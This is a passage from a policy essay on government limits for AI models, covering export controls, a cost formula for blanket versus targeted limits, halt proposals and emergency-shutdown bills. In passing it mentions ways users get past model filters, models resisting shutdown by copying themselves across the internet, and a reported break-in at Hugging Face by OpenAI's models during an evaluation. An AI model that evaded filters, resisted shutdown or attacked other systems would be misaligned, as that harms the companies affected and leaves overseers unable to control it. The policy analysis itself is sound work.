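| Most other countries | Limits on quantity, which better security or an agreement with Washington could raise | Only companies based in the first group could store them, in secure data centres |
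| Countries under an arms embargo, such as China and Russia | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The control on weights covered models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which was only a rough proxy for what a model could do. The rule exempted models whose weights the developer had already published.

Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia opposed the rule from the start. Nvidia had an obvious interest in selling more chips. In April 2025 seven Republican senators asked Lutnick to withdraw the rule, arguing that it burdened American companies and would push other countries toward cheap Chinese substitutes. The concern about substitutes is serious because a country that cannot buy enough American chips may well buy Chinese ones, and Washington then loses its influence over how the country uses them. But this too was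 a forecast, since the rule had not yet taken effect.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one. Kessler told enforcement staff not to enforce the old rule in the meantime, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The department gave no date or details for the replacement, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule*.

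BIS issued three pieces of guidance the same day. It warned companies about using certain advanced Chinese chips, described the warning signs of smuggling, and explained that exporting chips may require a licence if the exporter knows the chips will be used to train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in an embargoed country. Jenner & Block considers this largely a restatement of existing policy. The guidance preserved some protection against adversaries getting chips, but it did not replace the control on model weights.

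That loss is easy to exaggerate. American developers have strong commercial reasons not to hand their best closed models to anyone, and an export licence requirement does not stop theft. The control's security standard for data centres abroad was probably more useful, because it would have made copies of the weights harder to steal.

Complexity and breadth are also different faults. The Diffusion Rule was complex partly because it treated Canada, Brazil and China differently, and a simpler rule would have had to treat some of them alike. Thirteen months after the repeal, the department wrote a very simple but broad restriction, the worldwide licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Diffusion Rule would not have settled the dispute over that requirement, because it controlled weights rather than use, but it shows how officials could have treated Canada and Russia differently.

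### Judging an amendment

Lawmakers can weaken a rule by removing the means of enforcing it, even if what it prohibits stays the same. In 2025 Supervisor Matt Dorsey proposed to limit private lawsuits under San Francisco's ordinance, calling them "baseless but costly". His proposal would have left the text of the facial-recognition ban unchanged. The digital-rights group EFF replied that a private right to sue is essential because officials who police other officials rarely have the resources to do it. The effect of such a change therefore depends on who can still enforce the rule, as well as on what it prohibits.

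The test also depends on how specifically the original rule defines the harm. The EU wrote the AI Act to protect "health, safety and fundamental rights", and almost any surviving duty protects those to some extent. A more informative test is whether anyone still has a duty to prevent the most specific harm the rule addresses, such as biased decisions by a hiring system.

The reasons people give for a change can also indicate how closely it will fit the problem. San Francisco's employees could point to particular harmless phones that the ban made illegal, and an exemption based on such cases can be about as broad as the problem. Companies that complain of a general burden give lawmakers much less help in deciding what to remove, and the easiest way to reduce a burden is to remove the duty that causes it. Such complaints can still be true, since a business may be unable to identify particular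 harmless cases without first spending a great deal of money to find out which of its systems the rule covers.

A change that fails the test can still be justified. Voters in San Francisco were entitled to decide that catching fleeing drivers was worth some loss of privacy, and a legislature may conclude that its predecessor exaggerated a danger. The debate should then be about whether the protection was worth having, and calling the change a technical correction hides what people are giving up.

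Delay is the hardest kind of change to judge when lawmakers make it. Colorado's first postponement left every duty in its act intact, but the legislature replaced the act before any of them took effect. The EU's high-risk duties also remain intact in the law, and the regulation requires the Commission to have the supporting guidance and standards ready in time. If the guidance and standards are late again, companies will have the same good reason to ask for another postponement in 2027.

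## When a broad limit is the better choice

San Francisco's supervisors took a limited risk when they exempted city phones from their facial-recognition ban, because residents would have lost only some privacy until someone corrected a badly drawn exemption. An exemption for a model that can help design a pandemic virus is riskier, because a single misuse could do harm that correcting the rule would not undo. A limit that stops thousands of harmless users may then be the best one available, particularly while nobody can reliably tell them from the few dangerous ones.

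### The advantages of simple rules

A blanket limit takes one decision, so officials can impose it the day they learn of a danger. A targeted limit takes longer because somebody has to define the dangerous use, build a way to detect it and test whether the detection works. Eighteen days passed between the June order against Fable 5 and its repeal, and Anthropic needed some of that time to train a filter against a single bypass.

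A blanket limit is easier to check. If nobody may run a certain model, an inspector can establish a violation just by finding it running. If only approved chemists may run it for approved research, the inspector also has to learn who used it and why, which may mean reading private work. A blanket limit also gives officials fewer chances to favour their friends, because there is no list of approved users.

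A broad limit is also harder to evade. Someone who wants forbidden help from a filtered model can rephrase the request, split it into innocent-looking parts or borrow an approved user's account. None of these methods works on a model that is offline, although the person may be able to use a different model.

The most important argument for a broad limit is that some harms can't be undone. Officials can lift a limit that proves too broad, and most people can then go back to work, but if a limit is too narrow and someone releases a deadly virus, tightening it afterwards won't save the people who have already died. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, recommends that governments intervene only in AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. A shutdown can also cause permanent losses, such as when a start-up goes bankrupt, but most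 losses from a short shutdown are recoverable.

### Comparing the costs

Whether these advantages justify a blanket limit depends on how much it destroys and how good the alternative is. Five quantities cover most of the problem:

- B is the value of the legitimate use that a blanket limit blocks.
- H is the harm that a blanket limit prevents.
- f is the share of B that a targeted limit still blocks.
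- l is the share of H that slips past a targeted limit.
- c is the cost of sorting, such as running filters and checking identities.

A blanket limit prevents H and destroys B, so its net benefit is H − B. A targeted limit prevents (1 − l)H, destroys fB and costs c, so its net benefit is (1 − l)H − fB − c. The targeted limit is therefore better when:

(1 − f)B > lH + c

A blanket limit is the better choice when the harm that would get through under a targeted limit, plus the cost of sorting, is greater than the legitimate value users would get back.

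Suppose a blanket limit blocks uses worth $100 million a month (B = 100). A targeted limit still blocks a tenth of that value (f = 0.1), fails to prevent a fifth of the harm (l = 0.2) and costs $5 million a month to run. If the harm is $60 million a month, the targeted limit gives users back $90 million at a cost of $17 million ($12 million in harm and $5 million to run), so it is clearly better. If the harm is $1 billion a month, it still gives back $90 million, but the cost rises to $205 million and the blanket limit is better.

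Officials can also do nothing. The table shows the net benefit of each choice, compared with having no limit, for four possible sizes of the harm.

| Harm (H) | Targeted limit | Blanket limit | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −7 | −90 | No limit |
| 60 | 33 | −40 | Targeted limit |
| 200 | 145 | 100 | Targeted limit |
| 1,000 | 785 | 900 | Blanket limit |

With these numbers, having no limit is best if the harm is below about 19, a targeted limit is best if it is between about 19 and 425, and a blanket limit is best if it is above 425. But a blanket limit is better than no limit once the harm passes 100. If the harm is 200, an official can truthfully say that a blanket limit did more good than damage, even though a targeted limit would have done better.

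When the potential harm is large, the share of harmful use that a targeted limit misses matters far more than the harmless use it blocks or what it costs to run. At a harm of 1,000, even a targeted limit that blocked no harmless use and cost nothing to run would be worse than a broad one, because it would let through 200 of harm to save 100 of legitimate use. If engineers reduce the share missed from a fifth to a twentieth, the targeted limit becomes the better choice, preserving 90 of legitimate use against 55 in remaining harm and running costs. It would still be better if this improvement meant blocking 30% of harmless use instead of 10%. Someone who wants to replace a ban on a very dangerous system should therefore try first to catch more of the harmful use, even if that means blocking some harmless use.

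### Short holds

A blanket limit can be right for a few days or weeks even if a targeted one would be better in the long run. Suppose the harm is 300 a month and the only available filter misses half of it. A targeted limit would restore 90 in benefits, but it would let through 150 in harm and cost 5, so officials should block everything while engineers improve the filter. Once the filter misses only a fifth, the harm let through falls to 60 and the targeted limit becomes the better choice. In this example, the blanket limit should end once the filter misses less than about 28% of the harm.

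The case for a hold usually weakens each day for other reasons too. People can postpone a few days' work, as the South Korean volunteers did when they gave up language models, but a firm that cannot serve its clients for a month starts to lose them. Attackers have time to find another model. Testers learn how serious the danger is, so officials can no longer cite ignorance as a reason for caution. If the hold was meant to give software companies time to repair a flaw, its purpose ends when they finish.

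If testers instead find that the danger is worse than expected, officials have a new reason they can give for keeping the broad limit.

The case for a broad hold depends on someone using the time to build a filter or run tests, because without that work the hold is no different from a ban.

The June order worked partly as a pause, during which Anthropic and government researchers built and tested a filter. It was easiest to defend over the first weekend, before anyone had tested how serious the bypass was. But because the order had no end date, the government did not have to justify continuing it each week.

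### What the formula leaves out

H is usually a guess about something that has not happened. Suppose a successful attack would cause a loss of 100,000. An official who puts the chance at 1% gets an H of 1,000 and wants a blanket limit, while a colleague who puts it at 0.1% gets an H of 100 and wants a targeted one. Both estimates may be reasonable, and the officials may have no way to find out which is right before they have to decide. Officials also have a reason to guess high, since the public will blame them much more for an attack than for work that a limit prevented.

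The formula also undervalues defensive use. B includes what a hospital would pay for a tool that finds flaws in its network, but not the harm from attacks on other people that fixing those flaws would prevent. If a ban takes the tool from defenders and they fail to prevent 150 of harm, the net benefit of the blanket limit in the table's last row falls from 900 to 750. A targeted limit that let the defenders keep working would then be better, with a net benefit of 785. The security experts who protested against the June order were in effect claiming that this omitted harm was large.

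A ban on one model prevents less harm when people can switch to rival systems. If 80% of the harmful use moves to another company's model, an H of 1,000 becomes 200, and the targeted limit is better. But if 80% of the harmless use moves too, B falls to 20 and the blanket limit is again better, because harmless users now lose so little. The choice therefore depends on which group can switch more easily. A criminal who needs one rare ability may find no substitute, or may need only a stolen password to a rival service.

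Finally, adding up gains and losses doesn't show who gets them. A limit can protect a power company in Ohio while harming a travel agency in Bologna that nobody compensates. People may reasonably reject a limit that passes the test if the same small group keeps bearing the losses.

### MIRI's proposal to halt new development

Some researchers think the harm from future AI could be so large that even a very small leak would be unacceptable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, to lead to human extinction if developers build it with anything like present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains MIRI's draft treaty to stop this. The United States and China would lead the treaty, which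 could last for decades.

The draft restricts new AI very broadly but is fairly permissive about existing AI. It mostly restricts training and research, not deployment. Its restrictions on training are based on the number of arithmetic operations that go into a model, a rough measure of the scale of the work. MIRI's *Summary* gives some of the details in a table.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
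|---|---|
| Using existing AI models | Allowed, with monitoring of large groups of chips |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| Research toward more capable general-purpose AI | Controlled or prohibited |
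| Narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars | Allowed |

These thresholds are strict. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted maximum of computing power, and training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than ten times the maximum. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. A well-funded university laboratory owns roughly that much, but an ordinary home computer would be exempt.

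Counting the operations used in training is a crude way to identify dangerous models, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody knows what scale of training would produce one. They set the limit low because setting it too high could be catastrophic. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive chips, so inspectors can also verify the limit by finding the chips and monitoring their use.

The restriction on research is the most controversial part, and Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea. They include one because better methods cut the number of operations needed to reach a given ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could match today's largest permitted training run with a hundredth of the computing power. Inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually people's own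 computers. A broad limit on research could therefore prevent a much more intrusive limit on everyone else.

There is a similar reason to act before dangerous models exist. Scher and colleagues argue that once a model can cause a catastrophe just by answering requests, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which takes more invasive measures. But a government that adopted their November 2025 draft unchanged now would leave models such as Mythos 5 in use, which American officials thought dangerous enough to withdraw seven months after the draft was published. It would probably need some targeted limits on deployment too.

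### How the halt would end

Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for lifting the restrictions. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Experts would have to agree that the researchers' methods work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project that the whole world could monitor. The draft leaves the details open.

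Smaller changes could come sooner. A technical body would update the thresholds as methods improved, and its head could make emergency changes for up to thirty days without approval from the treaty's council. Countries would review the agreement every three years, and a member could leave after twelve months' notice. If engineers can build tamper-resistant controls into chips, inspectors could also permit more safe uses with fewer visits.

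The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either could veto a change. The veto protects each country from the other, but a country that benefited from the halt could use it to prolong the halt for reasons unrelated to safety. A condition such as expert agreement may also never be met, because a few determined sceptics could always point to a remaining doubt.

Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would give up beneficial AI and the American lead, and would hurt industry and financial markets. They also accept that inspectors who track chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. They argue that superintelligence in a company's hands would be worse, since perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. That comparison depends on superintelligence arriving soon; otherwise, the world would take on the risk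 of inspections for little benefit.

Another objection is that a halt of a few years would be enough, because AI systems could do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be able to solve the problem or may not be trustworthy, while more capable ones would increase the danger the halt is meant to prevent. They add that leaders who agreed to a long halt could still end it early. That is formally true, but the veto would make it harder.

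The draft would also permit sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. The formula has no term for the chance that enforcing a limit starts a war. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for the agreement now, so they propose starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information about large training runs.

### Plan A and slower development

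The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its forecast *AI 2027*, published a competing proposal in July 2026. *AI 2040* describes the proposal as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the argument is that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

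In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026), who helped with the writing, explains how the limits would work. The two countries would locate about 98.5% of the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that both could inspect. After a temporary stop to new training runs, companies could train more capable models up to a shared ceiling, which both countries would raise together by the same amount. Businesses would keep using AI throughout, and people everywhere would get access to the new models.

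In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project describes a scenario in which development would pause in the mid-2030s at models about as good as the best human experts. Those models would work on alignment inside secure data centres, and the pause could continue indefinitely if they did not solve it. Change would still feel very fast during the slowdown. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles each year, and by 2036 only 8% of Americans have jobs.

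Plan A contains some blanket limits. Companies would have to publish how they train their models, but nobody could release the weights of a frontier model, because anyone could then remove its safeguards. New data centres would be built where a rival could easily seize them, with America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, each country would destroy its own new chips so the other couldn't take them. The aim is to let countries relax the limits on AI while still being able to restore them.

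Kokotajlo also favours a smaller step in the United States. Companies might have to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and no more than 20% for research and development. This is a good example of a broad limit on developers that restricts other people very little, because it would slow the development of new models without cutting off any user's access.

### Objections to Plan A

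Someone would have to decide when to raise the ceiling. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, points out that the scenario contains no clear procedure for this. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators think this is fine, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents argue by phone until China gives way. The essay questions whether either country would expose its economy to a rival on such terms. Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and that even this arrangement would improve on the present one. He may be right, but a moving ceiling would still require far more decisions than a fixed number of operations, as in MIRI's draft.

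The essay also warns of surveillance. Kokotajlo says conversations with chatbots would stay private, but according to the essay, only a small share of the world's chips would carry a firm guarantee against keeping users' data. Governments would have physical access to the data centres, and nothing would force them to respect the guarantee. Kokotajlo answered that other plans would be worse for privacy, but conceded that Plan A "would still work OK" with far more private use and without the ban on publishing weights, which suggests that two of the plan's broadest restrictions are wider than necessary.

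Séb Krier, who previously worked for the UK government, objects that Plan A resembles central planning and leaves too little room for trial and error. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project replies that a slower pace would give companies and regulators ten more years to learn from their mistakes, and that regulators would ban only the most dangerous research. It adds that the president can already block a model with export controls. The June order supports this, but it also shows that officials may need little evidence to use such a power, which is a reason to be careful about giving them better tools.

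Publishing all research would destroy much of AI companies' most valuable property. *total research transparency would be nice*, by a staff member at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, is sympathetic to the idea but predicts that governments will settle for something narrower, based on outside auditors. Auditors could check for dangerous practices without exposing most trade secrets. But the public would learn less about how companies had shaped their models and would have to trust the auditors.

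A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that the plan is not strict enough, because limits on data centres could fail if researchers publish a method for building superintelligence on modest hardware. The commenter would ban new models but allow those already in wide use, much as MIRI's draft would. The AI Futures Project responds that Plan A is meant to slow such discoveries, and that stopping researchers from talking would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

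Finally, some people reject the premise. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, finds the scenario implausible because he does not believe superintelligence would be close to all-powerful. The newsletter replies that anyone who expects no superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A. In the formula, Lee's view corresponds to a much smaller H, and no improvement to the plan's details would change his mind.

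### Halting or slowing

The choice between MIRI's draft and Plan A depends largely on how long an agreement would last. The formula assumes that a blanket limit prevents all of the harm, but a treaty may collapse. Alexander notes that the New START treaty on nuclear weapons expired in 2026 and that the Iran nuclear agreement barely lasted two years. A country could also train a dangerous model on the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed, although Alexander reports that this would take more than a decade. As hardware improves, dangerous training needs fewer chips, which are easier to hide.

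If the halt collapsed, the race would resume, and the world would have less safety research from advanced AI. The AI Futures Project thinks the halt could plausibly collapse within about ten years, according to passages quoted in *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*. It accepts that a halt would be better if the agreement were stable and more capable AI did not help much with safety. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that such help would be reliable. He expects people who work on alignment with AI to reach wrong answers and continue anyway, though he thinks an attempt at Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop.

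Whether a halt is safer than Plan A depends on how stable the halt is. Kokotajlo puts the chance of a total catastrophe at about 15% even if countries adopt Plan A, and thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people if the race continues. As a rough calculation, suppose a race has a 60% chance of catastrophe and a halt is dangerous only if it collapses into a race. The halt is then safer than Plan A only if its chance of collapsing is below one in four. Nobody can measure that chance today, and people who agree about almost everything else could disagree about whether it is that low.

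## How to write a targeted limit

Most restrictions will be much narrower than a worldwide halt, and officials will write many of them in a hurry. Careful drafting can help a targeted limit prevent more harm and block less harmless use.

Two bills introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 contain useful wording. The *FRONTIER Act* would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model in an emergency. The *AI Kill Switch Act* would require large AI companies to build ways to shut down their systems, wholly or in part, and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a company to use them after a serious incident. These bills and the earlier cases suggest ten principles for writing a targeted limit.

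### Name the harm

An order should state the harm officials fear and how the model would contribute to it. Lutnick's letter didn't make clear whether Anthropic had to fix a jailbreak or keep out foreign spies. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would have to describe "with reasonable particularity" the circumstances that create the risk. The risk would also have to involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

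A list of harms omits any that its drafters did not foresee, and a short list can also omit known dangers. Semafor reports that Senator Ted Cruz has described a rival Senate bill as addressing "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". A law limited to those threats would not have covered the hacking that worried officials in June. A minimum size excludes harm spread across many small incidents. If criminals used one model for 1,000 separate ransomware attacks costing $5 million each, the total would be $5 billion, but no single attack would come near the threshold.

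### Measure the added danger

Officials should ask how much a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. Anthropic's tests suggest that attackers could get the same help from three weaker models as from Fable 5. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 achieved little. The FRONTIER Act includes a similar test, counting a model's help with a weapon only if that help "is not publicly available".

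How much risk a new model appears to add depends on what officials compare it with. Suppose each new model makes attackers 20% more effective than the one before. No single release looks alarming, but after five releases attackers are about two and a half times as effective as they were at the start. Officials could catch this cumulative increase by comparing every model with the same fixed baseline, such as what people could do without AI.

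Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer cannot excuse giving dangerous information by showing that a rival's model gives it too, because the information must be available from somewhere other than a general-purpose AI model. The bill is less clear about practical help, such as writing an attack program.

If several models exceed the baseline, officials should restrict them all or explain why restricting one would help.

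The methods for measuring added danger are also immature. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a blueprint for federal AI rules, warns that the blueprint's severe-risk evaluations and outside audits depend on methods that do not yet exist. Until better methods exist, officials should at least record the comparison they made so that others can check it.

### Use computing power only as a first screen

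No agency can run lengthy tests on every chatbot. The computing power used in training is an easy way to decide which models to test, because developers know it in advance and small companies rarely use much. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a threshold of 10²⁵ and applies only to companies with large AI revenues or research budgets. De Mooy calls computing power "a screen, not a definition of risk". A model above the threshold should be tested for what it can do, and only the results should justify a restriction.

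Any fixed threshold measured in computing operations becomes outdated as methods improve. MIRI's researchers estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years. Anthropic accepts that rules may eventually need a threshold based on abilities instead. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise its threshold but never lower it, which keeps the rule from spreading to start-ups but will eventually leave dangerous models uncovered.

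The AI Kill Switch Act instead uses a price threshold, covering systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million to rent. That threshold will also drift as computing gets cheaper, but the Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year and could raise or lower the threshold.

### Restrict the smallest separable part

A limit should apply to the smallest part of a system that poses the danger and that the provider can separate from the rest. That might be a function such as running code, a group of users or one version of the model. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary restrict particular people, purposes or channels of access, or make a restriction depend on whether certain safeguards are in place. For example, an order could stop a model from answering virology questions until the developer installs a better filter, without restricting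 anything else.

The bill permits narrow orders but does not require officials to start with one. Once an order is in place, the Secretary must cancel any part that is not needed to prevent the imminent risk, and must answer a developer's cancellation request within 14 days.

By default, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. This stops a developer from evading the order with a slightly altered copy. It may also keep a repaired version offline until the Secretary agrees to release it.

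Narrow limits are easier to get around, and some dangerous abilities are hard to separate from useful ones, as Moonshot found with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In such cases officials may need a wider limit.

### Build the separations in advance

An order can only use distinctions that the provider's systems can make. In June, for example, Anthropic's systems could not distinguish foreign users from American ones.

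The AI Kill Switch Act has the best answer to this problem because it would require large providers to be able to suspend a single account, user or pattern of use, as well as the whole system. The Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring smaller steps, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports concern that shutdown orders could disrupt businesses. Moving to an earlier version would let many of them keep working.

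If providers had to record every user's nationality in case an order required it, they would hold sensitive data on hundreds of millions of people for an emergency that might never happen. Separating accounts, organisations and capabilities makes more sense, because providers already need to do much of this to catch misuse. Making restrictions easier to apply may also tempt officials to use them more often.

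A kill switch will not work in every emergency. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* points out that capable models can resist a shutdown, for instance by copying themselves across the internet.

### Give notice unless the danger is immediate

Anthropic had ninety minutes' warning on 12 June, and its customers had almost none. A few days' notice gives the developer a chance to fix the problem and a hospital time to move to another system. The FRONTIER Act requires notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger is too immediate to allow this. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a company that receives an order to tell users how the order may affect them.

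A warning also gives attackers a reason to act before the order takes effect, and officials who can skip the warning by declaring an emergency may do so too readily. An order can reduce both problems by stopping the dangerous function at once and giving people who use the other functions perhaps a week to wind down.

### Publish the criteria

De Mooy argues that a developer should be able to predict, before it finishes training a model, whether the model will need a review. Published criteria also make favouritism easier to spot. However, developers may train a model to pass, so officials should publish the abilities that concern them and the standard of evidence but keep the test questions secret.

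The FRONTIER Act has two weaknesses here. First, the Secretary must publish final orders but not provisional ones, which can last 45 days. The June episode took 18 days, so under the Act the public might never have seen a similar order, although Congress would have received a copy within three days. Second, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before a final order only if the department has published methods for doing so, which means officials could avoid the assessment by publishing no methods.

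### Set an expiry date

If a restriction has an expiry date, officials have to justify continuing it, and the developer doesn't have to persuade them to end it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order lapses after 45 days at most and a final order after 90. Each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts, and the Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. De Mooy wants a similar rule for pre-release reviews, so that the developer could release its model when the time runs out unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it.

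Renewal can become routine, since officials who let an order lapse risk being blamed for the next attack. The FRONTIER Act doesn't limit the number of renewals, so an order could last for years, ninety days at a time. An order can also expire too early if testing is slow or the developer stalls. Its length should therefore match the time the work takes, such as a week to check a report or a month to build a filter.

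### State what evidence would lift or reimpose the limit

The FRONTIER Act requires each order to state the conditions for ending it and to describe any repair that would remove the danger. This prevents open-ended demands, such as a demand for proof that no jailbreak exists.

A good condition for lifting a limit is a test that the developer can pass. For example, an order might end once independent testers have made 300 attempts to get past a new filter and failed every time. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, all 300 would fail only about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. 300 failures are therefore fairly good evidence that the success rate is below 1%. Equally good evidence that it is below 0.1% would require about 3,000 attempts, all of them failures. Both figures apply only to the methods tested, and a real attacker may invent another.

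The order should also state what would bring the limit back. Lutnick left this vague when he lifted the June restrictions. A clearer order would reinstate the limit if a tester used a bypass to obtain a named ability that other public tools do not provide.

Conditions written on the first night may turn out to measure the wrong thing. Officials should be able to revise them if they give their reasons.

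### Provide quick, independent review

Someone outside the department should be able to check an order within days. The FRONTIER Act gives the developer a hearing where the Secretary must justify the order, but the Secretary also decides the result and can take 30 days. Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except to hear claims that the law itself is unconstitutional.

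The AI Kill Switch Act provides a faster review. A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the department has five days to answer. If the department doesn't answer, the request counts as refused. The company can also go to the D.C. Circuit without waiting for a second order. Neither bill gives customers a role in the department's review, though they may bear much of the loss.

Judges may know little about AI, so they could lift a necessary limit or defer to officials who are wrong. Both risks would be smaller if the limit stayed in force during a short review and an independent technical expert advised the judge.

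### Four proposals compared

Anthropic and the Center for American Progress have also proposed ways for the government to restrict a model. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for a legal power to "block or deter dangerous deployments". The company later circulated a draft bill in Congress. The bill leaked in October, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes its main terms. The Center for American Progress has not written a bill, but says Congress may need to give the president a temporary power with safeguards.

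| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft | Center for American Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | An incident that has already happened, such as a loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills 10 people or costs $100 million | Imminent risk of similar size from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control | A risk to national security, with no threshold |
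| Scope | All or part of a model's development, deployment or internal use | Anything from one account to the whole system, in proportion to the incident | A model's development, deployment or internal use | Any model, including open ones |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No expiry date | No fixed period reported | Temporary |
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | The president |
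| Review | Hearing in the department, then courts after a final order | Reconsideration by the department, and the D.C. Circuit | The judge decides before the model has to stop | Courts, with a possible override by Congress |

Judging by the public evidence, the first three proposals would have given officials little basis for the June order. The AI Kill Switch Act would have required an incident first, and none had occurred. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would have needed to persuade a judge that a few minor software flaws pointed to an imminent catastrophe.

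It is less certain that the FRONTIER Act would have stopped it, because a provisional order needs only a preliminary judgement. Lutnick could have issued one on 12 June and kept it in force until 27 July without a court reviewing his evidence.

Lutnick might also have avoided the Act altogether. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes emergency orders as the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick based his letter on the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, so the department could argue it was acting for a different reason. The Center for American Progress's proposal would close this gap by requiring disclosure and court review whatever legal power officials use.

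Critics consider the FRONTIER Act both too strong and too weak. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI says the act's rulemaking and shutdown powers are among the easiest for a hostile president to abuse. The lack of early court review makes such abuse a serious concern.

The complaint that the bill is too weak is about its thresholds, which Anthropic's draft also uses. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* argues that these thresholds would have missed the summer's break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The break-in did not kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The thresholds also cover possible harm, but officials would still have struggled to show that a catastrophe of that size was imminent.

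The AI Kill Switch Act is too weak for dangers that officials need to stop before anyone is hurt, such as the release of a virus. It is also too broad, because its definition of a loss of control can include a system that pursues any unintended goal, however little harm results. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing. Its supporters cited the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI could argue that the bill would not cover the break-in because it happened during an evaluation. The better reading is that a test is no longer controlled once a model attacks another company.

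Anthropic's draft has drawn the harshest criticism. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whom thezvi quotes, reads it as requiring the department to show that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe. On his reading, the court would also weigh the harm to the developer and would not defer to the department's judgement. He thinks this could make it harder to block a model than it is now. thezvi says the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes cannot be undone.

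David Sacks made the opposite criticism of the draft, saying that its lower threshold for frontier models could affect much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), a Russian news report. That seems exaggerated if the draft keeps the limits in Anthropic's framework, which would exempt any company whose annual AI revenue is $500 million or less and whose annual spending on AI research is $1 billion or less.

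Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, promised to reconsider the thresholds and the process for blocking models. He also said the draft would not replace export controls. If those controls stay in place, the Commerce Department could send another letter like the one in June without going to a judge, so the draft's strict test would protect developers much less than it appears to.

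A weaker form of the requirement to consider alternatives is still worth keeping. In an emergency, officials may be unable to prove that nothing else would work, but they can list the narrower measures they considered and explain why they rejected them.

The Center for American Progress's proposal sets no threshold or time limit, so it is too general to call weak or strong. A congressional override would do little during a short emergency, because Congress rarely acts within weeks.

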